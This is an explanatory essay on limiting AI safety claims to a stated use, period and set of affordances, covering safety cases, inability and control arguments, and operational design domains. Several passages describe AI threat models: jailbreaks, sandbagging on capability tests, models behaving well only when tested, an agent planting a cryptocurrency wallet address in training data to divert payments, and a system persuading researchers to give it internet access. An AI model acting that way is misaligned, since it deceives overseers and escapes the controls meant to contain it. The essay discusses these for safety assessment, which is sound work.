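# Limiting AI safety claims to a stated use, period and set of affordances

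## What a bounded safety claim says

A bounded safety claim is a claim that the risk from an AI system is acceptable in a stated deployment context, with stated affordances, for a stated period. The deployment context covers who uses the system, for what purpose, in what setting and under what oversight. Affordances are the system's resources and opportunities to affect the world, such as tools, internet access, credentials and memory. The people who develop and test AI models increasingly make bounded claims instead of simply calling a model safe.

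An invented example shows the difference. In the short form, a developer says "this model is safe". In the long form, the same developer says of a model that writes and examines computer code:

> Until 31 March 2027, engineers at twenty vetted security firms may use this model to look for flaws in their own firms' code. It runs in a closed environment with a code interpreter but no internet access or stored passwords. We estimate that the chance of it contributing to a cyberattack costing more than $10 million in that period is below one in a thousand, which we regard as acceptable. We will review this claim early if we retrain the model, if anyone gives it a new tool, or if it acts outside the closed environment.

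A bounded safety claim, written out in full, specifies the users, tasks, affordances, harm, acceptable level of risk, end date and events that would trigger a reassessment. If the acceptable risk is set at one in a thousand, a reader may find that too high or doubt that the system meets it, but knows what to dispute.

### The parts, and what goes wrong without them

If the developer doesn't specify the users, nobody can tell what skill and intentions the claim assumes. These matter because a security engineer and an extortionist can type the same request. How well-meaning users set up a system also matters. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) in small firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that the firms had probably never made consciously. Vendors specify tasks precisely when they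 evaluate a model, so their results are a poor guide to how it will behave at a firm where someone described the job in a sentence. The firms studied had few resources, so the finding may not apply to a bank with a security department, but it is a reason to ask who will set up the system as well as who will use it.

Oversight belongs in the same category, and developers are often vague about it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complains that they point to a "human in the loop" without saying what the human is there to do. She lists nine possible roles, from correcting the system to being a "warm body".

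A developer must know a system's task to know which hazards to control. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

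The harm has to be explicit because "safe" means different things to different readers. A developer may have bioweapons in mind while a hospital is thinking of wrong doses. Khlaaf adds that AI researchers often equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm the intended behaviour itself can do. She keeps two terms apart here. A hazard is a condition that can result in harm, and the risk is the hazard's probability taken together with its severity:

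risk = probability of the hazard × severity of the harm

In one of her examples, the hazard is a language model that produces text biased against some groups. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as occasional, meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten.

That formula needs a threshold to show whether the risk is acceptable. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while testers of language models report that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) succeed in tens of percent of attempts. A successful jailbreak is not yet a harm, so whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the model is doing and for whom, which developers' safety frameworks largely leave out. The probability is the harder half of the formula. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning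 model determines how it learns, not what it learns, and she treats the likelihood of failure as an open problem outside her paper's scope. The "one in a thousand" is therefore the least supported part of the invented claim.

The end date (or validity window) and the reopening events (or re-assessment triggers) account for changes after the claim is made. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers have traditionally scrutinized the decision to deploy more closely than later updates. That approach is poorly suited to frontier AI, because developers update their models quickly and users adapt them further. A developer who names no events can alter the system and keep the old claim. If the developer names events but no date, somebody has to notice every change that matters, including changes outside the company, such as a new jailbreak or a better scaffold (the software around a model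 that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). With both, the claim expires on the set date even if nobody has noticed a change, and the named events reopen it earlier when a change cannot wait. Some developers already write such events into their policies.

### Affordances and the causal chain

Much of the case for bounded claims depends on the affordances. The most useful account of them here is *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems. They start from the effects an AI system has on the world and work backwards, asking at each step what an auditor could check.

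An AI system's effects come from its behaviours, meaning the actions and outputs it produces. Its behaviours depend on the affordances available to it and on its capabilities and propensities. A propensity is a tendency to do one thing rather than another. For example, GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful text, though jailbreaks showed that it was capable of doing so. Capabilities and propensities depend on the structure the system acquired in training, which depends on the learning process and on the computing power and data that went into it. The developer's decisions on security, deployment, training and governance affect all of these factors.

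A bounded safety claim covers the whole system, not only the model. A model is an architecture plus its weights, the numbers that training produces. A system also includes the standing instructions that precede every user's request, the prompts that a scaffold supplies, and any database from which the model retrieves text. These additions can change what the system can do. For example, a model with no skill in cyberattacks may learn it if someone puts an attack tool's manual into its standing instructions, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

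Internet access clearly shows the effect of affordances. Suppose the coding model from the invented claim runs on an isolated machine, and a user asks it to break into a company's server. The model can write attack code, but a person has to move the code to a networked computer, aim it at the server and run it. If the same model is connected to the internet through a scaffold that lets it send commands, it can look up which software the server runs, find that software's known flaws, try one, read the error message and try another. The model's weights and its tendency to comply are the same in both cases, but with internet access less of the attack depends on a person.

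Sharkey and colleagues use three terms for this:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. Internet access leaves them as they were.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. A system without internet access cannot browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator there.

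A bounded claim lists the affordances a system has on the day of writing, but the system may gain more later. Sharkey and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal on which researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities are large if it can talk the researchers into connecting it to the internet. A developer who lists a system's affordances should therefore also argue that the system cannot get more of them.

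They also argue that affordances may rise with capability in the strongest models, because a strong model is a more attractive target for theft and may be better able to copy itself out of its surroundings. In principle the two vary independently, since a developer can tightly restrict a strong model. But if they do rise together, limits on affordances are least dependable for the strongest models, which need them most.

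More recent work has refined the idea. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, argues that the tendency to misbehave lies in the underlying model, and that the tools available to the agent determine whether it leads to harmful action. The incidents it discusses involved agents that could take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending emails, running code and modifying databases. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. For example, an email account is an affordance, while being allowed to send messages from it without asking anyone is a permission. If a safety claim mentions only the account, it lacks the information an auditor would most want to know.

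### The precedent of the self-driving car

For a self-driving car, engineers call a list of this kind the operational design domain, meaning the set of conditions in which the car is designed to work. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* explains that SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on driving automation, includes limits of environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. The York guidance adds that engineers who cannot show sufficient safety within the stated conditions may need to narrow those conditions.

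A California permit shows how detailed the limits can be. In June 2023 the California DMV (2023), the state's motor-vehicle regulator, allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, which drives without a person's active control. The system could be used on designated highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog. Owners also had to watch a video on the system's capabilities before Mercedes-Benz would switch it on.

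A domain can also be wide. In the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), Waymo's deployment permit covers all hours, all weather and all speeds within a long list of named counties and cities, while the delivery company Nuro may drive at 25 to 35 miles per hour in fair weather. Under either permit, a police officer could tell whether a car was inside its limits.

California's current rules also tie the domain to evidence. They date from 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer must name the domain and certify that the car's design prevents it from driving itself anywhere else. It must also describe what the car does when it is outside the domain, such as handing control to the driver or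 coming to a safe stop. For most vehicles, the manufacturer must first have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. To change the approved operating parameters later, it must file an updated safety argument and, for most vehicles, drive at least 25,000 more test miles.

A general-purpose AI model comes with no such list. Its developer trains it to handle text on almost any subject, and customers decide afterwards whether it will draft letters, advise patients or run a company's servers. Khlaaf argues that the risk of such models is intractable to evaluate because they have too many applications, each with its own hazards. She contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" aircraft for every purpose. She proposes a domain for AI systems, with headings for the application,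 the people involved, the points at which the system can take in or cause harm, the protected groups it may affect and the assets at stake. Assessors would work through the headings once for each intended use.

Analysing the model once, for all uses, would probably be hard. Car engineers have tried something similar with components, under the name "safety element out of context", and McDermid and colleagues report from experience that it is difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several combinations. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

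The comparison with cars is weak in one respect, because a car can measure speed, daylight and rain for itself, while a language model has no comparable instrument for telling whether the person typing is a vetted engineer or what that person will do with the answer. Somebody else has to check, by controlling accounts, monitoring traffic or inspecting the customer, and much of the later argument about bounded claims is about how well they can do this.

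### Tests, safeguards and kinds of deployment

Capability tests give a model tasks to find out what it can do. They can prove that the model has an ability but, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, its behaviour in tests cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one.

Safeguards are measures that keep an AI system's abilities from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, and require a person's approval before a system runs code or spends money.

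A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users send it requests. The developer can therefore close an account or tighten a filter after release. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so whoever runs the model decides what it can access.

External deployment is use by people outside the company, with access limited to vetted partners or paying customers, or open to everyone. Internal deployment, which is use by the developer's own staff and systems, also needs bounds, and training may too. A model that learns from live conversations or the open internet has real affordances before its release, so Sharkey and colleagues prefer to track affordances rather than distinguish training from deployment.

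### The question, and four answers

The invented claim is more informative than "this model is safe", but it also depends on conditions missing from the shorter claim: that only the twenty firms' engineers use their accounts, that the environment stays closed, and that somebody would notice a new tool. Each condition needs its own evidence, which leaves open whether bounds make safety claims testable or only move the missing evidence elsewhere.

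One view is that safety is a property of a use, not of a model, so evidence could never support the unqualified claim. Another is that bounds make a claim testable, because anyone who writes a safety case must state conditions that others can check. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Some people would go further and have approval lapse unless the developer renews it with fresh evidence. Sceptics answer that the evidence is still missing, and that the developer now needs it for the access controls, contracts and monitoring instead of the model.

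## The view that safety belongs to a use, not to a model

On the most radical view, "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim, like "this rope is long enough". More testing would not settle whether it is true, because the claim is not definite enough to test until someone states what the model is for.

### The metal rod

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim (2023) starts from verification in engineering, which means checking that a thing meets its requirements. The check makes sense only if the thing could fail it. He gives the example of a metal rod, which engineers rate to carry a given load for a given time within a range of temperatures, all of which they can test. The rod may pass at one temperature and fail at another, and whether that matters depends on the machine it will be used in.

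Language models had no such rating when he wrote. Nobody had specified what a model must and must not do, or where people must not use it, and testers were still finding whole new classes of failure. Testers can red-team a model (attack it on purpose to find its weaknesses) to look for known kinds of failure, but without a standard they cannot say that it has passed. He concluded that verifying the safety of such a model is "meaningless". He argued that a developer should state what a model can safely do, test it against a relevant standard and tell people not to use it for anything else, and he counts a model released without these steps as unsafe.

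Several commenters on the post shared his worry but disagreed with his reasoning. One asked him to imagine a rod that meets a safety standard for some part of a car, and then the same rod in a world where nobody has written the standard. The car is equally safe in both worlds. Fitting the rod without a standard might be foolish, but that is because the engineer would know less. Another commenter pointed out that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe to be near, even though there is no standard for bears. And if a system killed 99% of life on Earth within ten years, nearly everyone would call it unsafe without asking for a specification.

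Commenters also disagreed about how much existing tests showed. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, had tried and failed to make GPT-4 do dangerous things. One commenter took this as evidence that GPT-4 is hard to use for such things, whether or not a standard exists. Another thought the result impressive for a new AI model, but compared it to a carmaker proving that a car's entertainment system never drives the car off a cliff.

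Manheim conceded that some things are safe even though nobody knows it, and offered a narrower title: if nobody can say how a system might be unsafe in some specific way, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way. The extinction example fits this version because killing most life on Earth is an informal but concrete way to fail. He still objected to people who call a model safe only because nobody has convinced them that it will hurt anyone.

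The narrower argument is much harder to reject, but it only requires a developer to name the harm. The claim "This model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent" meets that requirement and still covers every user, tool and date. The rod example therefore shows why a safety claim must name a harm, but we need a different argument to show that it must also state the context.

### What a model cannot know about its user

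Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make that argument, mainly for misuse, in *AI safety is not a model property*. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is tonight and that the details are in the attachment. Managers send such emails every day. The attachment makes this one phishing, and the fraudster has no reason to show it to the model. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models could write persuasive emails of this kind, tailored to a particular person from public information. They argue that the only way to stop a model writing phishing emails is to stop it writing emails at all.

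Training the model to resist jailbreaks would not help, because the fraudster has not tricked it or got round its training. They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs to obtain materials, keep cultures alive and avoid infecting himself, and most of his questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology. Someone who wants to put people off vaccines can request accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context himself. According to research they cite, true but misleading material on social media did 50 times more than false information to increase vaccine hesitancy.

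*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that wherever a developer sets the line for refusals, the model will turn away some legitimate users and help some adversaries. Some safety systems try to infer the user's context from the conversation, but an adversary can make one up. The paper proposes getting the context from a source that is harder to fake, such as a check on the user's identity or institution. Limiting a safety claim to vetted users follows the same reasoning.

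Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. The main one is to put defences against misuse where people encounter the attacks. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want assessors to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technology. A collaboration they belonged to had found that openly released models added little risk in detecting software flaws automatically, but substantial risk in creating intimate images without consent. Those findings concern models from early 2024, and assessors would have to repeat the analysis for today's models.

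The other two recommendations are that red-teaming should look for what attackers can newly do with a model, and that outsiders should lead it. The first would give defenders some warning, whereas asking whether people can misuse a model is uninformative because they always can. The second is needed because developers have a reason to avoid this work. A developer that finds a dangerous answer can fix it and avoid bad press, but one that builds the best hacking tool it can from its own model may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something hackers can use.

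The argument is strongest against a developer who wants certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that to be sure of not helping bioterrorists, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A developer who wants only to make an attack less likely can refuse the most suspicious requests and accept some misses, and a claim with a stated level of acceptable risk requires no more than that. The argument also applies better to a model that answers single questions than to an agent that does the whole job. An agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email that links to it and sends that email has access to most of the evidence of fraud. Attackers can hide this by splitting the work between accounts, but then they have to do more of it themselves. So the missing context probably shrinks as people give models longer tasks.

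Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that people go on treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could establish before release whether a model was safe enough, and would be liable only if its guarantees failed. If safety depends on the use, the developer, the model's host and anyone who misuses it have to share responsibility, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good understanding of how to divide it.

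### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have always assessed machines in use. McDermid and colleagues call this approach downstream safety. An engineer begins with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, works back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve, and adds controls until the risk is acceptable. AI developers mostly practise upstream safety, which means measuring what a model can do, red-teaming it, and adding training and filters before anyone has settled on an application.

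The results of one approach are hard to use in the other. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version the York engineers examined, sets a threshold for models that can acquire resources and run additional copies of themselves. A downstream engineer cannot tell how bad that is, because the copies might be drawing cats or looking for signs of cancer. Similarly, developers know that models do worse on data unlike their training data, but someone putting a model into a car needs to know whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to send the car the wrong way.

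Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to join the two approaches. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: balanced between safety and other values such as privacy, integrated across technical and social questions, and grounded in established safety engineering. Their safety case for a whole system has four parts:

- **The ethical argument** is about whether the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
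- **The system argument** covers the machine or procedure that contains the model, together with its monitoring, backups and human oversight. It has to show that the system is safe within its defined operating context and also when it strays outside.
- **The purpose-specific model argument** covers a model that engineers have trained and tested for one job, and the data they used.
- **The general-purpose model argument** covers the capabilities and safeguards of a model such as GPT-4, with evaluations, audits and red-teaming as the evidence.

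The arguments about models support the argument about the system, which in turn supports the ethical argument. A finding about a general-purpose model can therefore be only part of a safety case.

One example comes from intensive care, where engineers trained a model to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can seriously harm these patients. The model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The engineers altered the model's inputs and penalised large jumps during training, which reduced the model's rate to 8%. They knew to look for these jumps because they had started by considering what could harm the patient, since a large change in a model's output is not dangerous in itself. The reduced rate is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and only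 someone who knows the ward could judge whether it is acceptable.

The scheme is a template, and Habli and colleagues say it urgently needs case studies on real systems. They adapted the least mature part, on general-purpose models, from an early proposal by other researchers, and note that this line of work has not yet had independent scrutiny.

A system can make almost any model harmless if it restricts the model enough. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover (2026) imagines a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, it can only give one of those two answers, and the credit for that belongs to the engineer who built the system. But few people would pay for such a chatbot. General-purpose models are useful because their outputs are varied, and the more varied the outputs, the less the surrounding system can guarantee.

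### Why AISI would not call a system safe

The UK government avoided the unqualified claim from the beginning. When it set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any particular system as "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) repeated both points and explained that safety testing was a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice.

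This position is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor's. In a later post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute again said that the science was too new for it to certify systems, which leaves open the possibility that it will certify them when the science matures. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even better tests of the model alone would leave most questions about misuse unanswered. The institute comes closer to their view elsewhere in the post, where it says that factors outside an AI system can influence the risk, which makes the risk difficult to assess by evaluating only the system.

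In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance and that the government should go further. It called for evaluations in specific contexts, in collaboration with each sector's regulators and with new statutory powers.

But sector regulators could not do all of this work. McDermid and colleagues point out that a body such as the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has neither the legal authority nor the staff to consider risks beyond shipping. If the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries all failed together because they relied on the same model, no transport regulator would be in charge of the whole problem. McDermid and colleagues would leave such risks to a national AI regulator, along with direct uses of general-purpose models, such as influencing elections.

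### Which harms follow the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment. He argued that deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. His claim is about where to act, while theirs is mainly about what a safety question means. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that red-teaming and model training are useful and had allowed some exceptions to their rule, so the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. They and O'Keefe still disagree about how many harms are exceptions. One way to find out is to keep the model's output the same and change who receives it.

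Narayanan and Kapoor exempt sexual images of children from their rule, because these are harmful whoever asks for them. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests without learning anything about the user. Their essay originally exempted intimate images made without consent too, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has agreed. Many developers still refuse to generate any nudes, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this a worthwhile trade in their revised footnote, because people lose much less than they would if models stopped writing emails. This supports O'Keefe, since it shows that a harm can depend on context and still be best prevented in the model, as long as a blanket refusal takes little away from users.

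Factual errors are a mixed case because a model has the same error rate in every use, but the harm depends on the use. An investigation that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. A wrong polling date hurts a voter but not a novelist.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for this view. Habli and colleagues argue that a model able to help an amateur make a known pathogen cannot do harm on its own, since the amateur must also have the intention and the resources. That is true of any single user. But a company that offers a model to millions of people has to assume that a few of them have both, and nothing it knows about the deployment context rules them out. If the users are engineers at twenty vetted firms, a safety claim can rely on who they are. The wider the release, the more the claim has to rely on what the model can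 do and what it will refuse.

Some harms might come from the model itself, whoever is using it. One commenter under Manheim's post wrote that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications, but set aside "exotic concerns about inner-optimizers", meaning models that have learned to pursue goals of their own. Habli and colleagues generally insist on judging safety in context, but they regard a model hiding its behaviour during tests or undermining oversight as concerning in any context. They would not label such behaviour safe or unsafe before someone has chosen a use, but they want developers to ensure, with high confidence, that their models do not show it.

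Theft of a model's weights is also relevant here, because a thief can ignore every limit on users and tools. McDermid and colleagues group it with what aircraft engineers call particular risks, such as an engine bursting and cutting the power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

Deception in tests is the most serious of these exceptions for a bounded claim. If a model behaves well only while someone is testing it, the test results are unreliable for every use, however precisely the developer describes each one. A developer who relies on such tests therefore needs evidence, independent of any particular use, that the model is honest when tested.

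## The view that bounds make a claim testable

A developer who accepts that safety depends on the use still has to show that a particular use is safe. The usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in these industries had traditionally shown that they followed design rules, but critics argued that the rules did not encourage them to assess safety comprehensively.

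In a safety case, a developer must explain why its test results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just report that it ran the best available tests. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer therefore has to write down each step of the argument, along with the conditions under which the argument holds, so that other people can check those conditions.

### Breaking the claim into parts

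Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They sketch one for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The scope covers the model, its safeguards and who has access. The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people stays below one in ten million a year. The developer can't run the model for ten million years to test this, so it has to support the claim with smaller claims that somebody can check.

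*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of these smaller claims for cyberattacks. Its broad claim that the system cannot make attackers more capable is supported by a narrower one, that the system scored no higher than a junior security worker on a particular set of tasks. A reviewer cannot test the broad claim directly but can rerun the tasks.

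A developer has two main ways to turn a safety claim into claims it can test. Decomposition splits the claim into parts, for example one for each kind of cyberattack. Substitution replaces it with a claim about something similar, such as a set of puzzles instead of a real attack. Each method depends on an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write beside the argument as a "side-claim". Decomposition works only if the list of parts is complete, and substitution works only if the puzzles are similar enough to a real attack.

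They also list defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a step in the argument if they were true. For example, if the testers picked puzzles they expected the model to fail, its low score would mean little. A company may be reluctant to disclose the weak points in its own argument, but a reviewer will find them much faster if it does.

Some of the assumptions are not about the model's behaviour. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give two examples: that outsiders cannot steal the weights, and that companies with permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) will follow the terms of service. They want the developer to justify these assumptions before analysing the model's behaviour, and suggest that independent auditors test the claim about theft by attacking the developer's security.

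### What each bound removes from the burden of proof

To support a safety claim without bounds, a developer would have to show that its model is safe for any user, with any tool, for any purpose and forever. Each bound on the claim reduces what the developer has to show.

Limiting who can use an AI system removes potential attackers. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) discuss scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They imagine an agent that only a small number of an AI company's own employees can use, so the company does not have to work out what millions of strangers might ask it to do.

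A limit on affordances removes ways of causing harm. The imagined agent has no unrestricted internet access, so the company can leave out attacks that need a live connection, but it must still consider some attacks that end in the outside world. The agent prepares training data for other models, including one that will process invoices for a partner company. Balesni and colleagues point out that the agent could create a cryptocurrency wallet offline and write its address into the data, so that the invoice model later sends money to that wallet.

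A time limit removes the need to predict the distant future. Clymer and colleagues call the period of use the deployment window, and say that regulators would have to reassess the system before anyone extended it. The developer must argue that a model which cannot do something dangerous today will remain unable to do it throughout the window, even if it learns from its users or somebody builds a better scaffold. That is easier to argue for six months than for ten years. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for one year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting. Once the actual improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

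Balesni and colleagues claim only that their agent poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime". The time limit makes it easier to defend their assumptions that the agent's capabilities will not increase significantly during deployment and that monitoring and human review will keep working as well as they did in testing. They doubt that the second assumption holds over long periods, because people who check outputs become less vigilant when nothing goes wrong.

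The developer can also exclude some uses, such as medical diagnosis. It then needs no evidence about wrong diagnoses, although Buhl and colleagues note that it may have to explain how it will stop people from using the model for diagnosis.

A shorter window makes the threshold itself easier to meet only if the threshold is a total probability rather than a rate. Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million is a rate per year, so a model has to meet the same rate whether its window is six months or two years. Clymer and colleagues limit the total probability of a catastrophe during the window, for example to 0.1%, so a system that runs for less time meets the limit more easily. But a developer that used ten such windows in a row, each at the limit, would have accepted a total risk of about 1%, so a regulator who wanted to cap the total would have to set that cap separately.

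### An inability argument, step by step

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. In 2024, developers relied mostly on arguments of this kind, and Goemans and colleagues chose it for their template because it was the simplest and best understood. Their argument about cyberattacks runs as follows:

1. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They put no number on "unacceptable", because they think that linking test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that the field did not have.
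2. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. These cover all attacks by definition, so this step needs no evidence. Testers may be unable to foresee novel attacks, so here the developer has to show that it will watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline quickly if necessary.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the system cannot raise this person to the level of someone with one to three years of experience in security. The developer tests the easiest attacks first, since a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
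4. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer also sets the score that would count as dangerous, ideally by measuring how well people at each level of skill do without the model.
5. The developer runs the tasks in more than one way. In some tests people work with the model through a chat window, and in others the model works as an agent. Both matter because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that achieves more than he would by chatting with the model.
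6. The developer shows that the low score reflects the model's real limits. For the most demanding cases, testers give the model tools and a scaffold, fine-tune it on examples of success, and keep going until further effort gains little. They also have to rule out sandbagging, which means that a model deliberately does badly.

To rule out sandbagging, Balesni and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on a random half of the tests and scoring it on the other half. The two halves are very similar, so a model trained to do well on one should find it hard to sandbag on the other. This works less well for agents, whose tasks have many steps and can drift away from the training examples.

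Goemans and colleagues list many other defeaters. A novel attack might do damage before anyone notices, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable model. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list may have gaps. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. A hostile state might fine-tune the model on better data than the testers had. The developer can reduce some of these problems by consulting security agencies, having outsiders review the tasks, and setting the score that counts as dangerous low enough to allow for modest improvement after release.

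The length of the argument is also a weakness. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work should attach probabilities. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of six steps, and the doubts are independent, she should be only about 74% confident that all six hold. The six steps also cover only part of what a full safety case would need. AISI, whose staff helped write the template, calls it a proof of concept and says a full case might also have to show that the developer has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

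### Unable anywhere, or unable here

Clymer and colleagues explain inability with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant, he cannot steal the diamond wherever he is, and they call this an inability argument. If he is an adult in jail, only the jail stops him, and they call an argument that depends on the jail a control argument. In their version of inability, the claim has to hold even if the developer released the weights and removed every restriction.

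Balesni and colleagues allow a weaker form that covers only a given setting. Their example is a model with superhuman powers of persuasion used as a classifier. It can only sort inputs into categories, with no space to write out its reasoning. The model could be very dangerous elsewhere, but it has no way to persuade anyone in this setting.

Unlike an absolute inability claim, a claim about one setting no longer holds if someone steals the weights or the developer finds a new kind of customer, so the developer needs evidence about the setting as well as the model. This is fairly easy for the classifier, because an engineer can confirm that it outputs only category labels. It is harder for agents because, as Balesni and colleagues warn, a highly autonomous system might obtain affordances that nobody meant to give it.

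It can be unclear whether a limited claim is about inability or control. Balesni and colleagues use "control" for measures that would stop a model that was actively trying to cause harm, while Clymer and colleagues count isolation as a control measure. A missing internet connection could therefore count as either inability or control. The label matters less to the reviewer than whether the model would be dangerous if someone connected it, because that determines how much evidence the developer needs that it will stay disconnected.

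Limited claims become more important as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would have some of the dangerous capabilities that inability arguments must rule out. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also expects inability arguments to fail for sufficiently advanced systems. A developer that can no longer claim its model is unable to cause a harm may still be able to make that claim for one group of users in one place. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats constrained claims as a separate type from claims about capability, though it expects real safety cases to mix the types.

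### A coding agent for 200 firms

An invented example shows how bounds affect the amount of testing needed. A developer wants to offer a coding agent to 200 vetted software firms for six months, without internet access. It is worried that the agent will destroy data nobody asked it to touch. Each firm will give the agent about two tasks a week, or 50 over the six months, for a total of 10,000. The developer wants to show that the expected number of such failures over those tasks is at most one.

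It runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of getting *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At a failure rate of 3/*n*, the agent would fail 3*N*/*n* times on average over *N* tasks. To keep that average at one or less, *n* has to be at least 3*N*. The developer therefore needs 30,000 clean tests for its 10,000 tasks.

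| Firms | Period | Tasks | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 months | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 6 months | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 200 | 12 months | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 20,000 | 6 months | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Halving either the number of firms or the length of the window halves the number of tests needed. A developer that could run 30,000 tests but not three million could therefore support the claim about 200 firms but not the one about 20,000 for the same agent.

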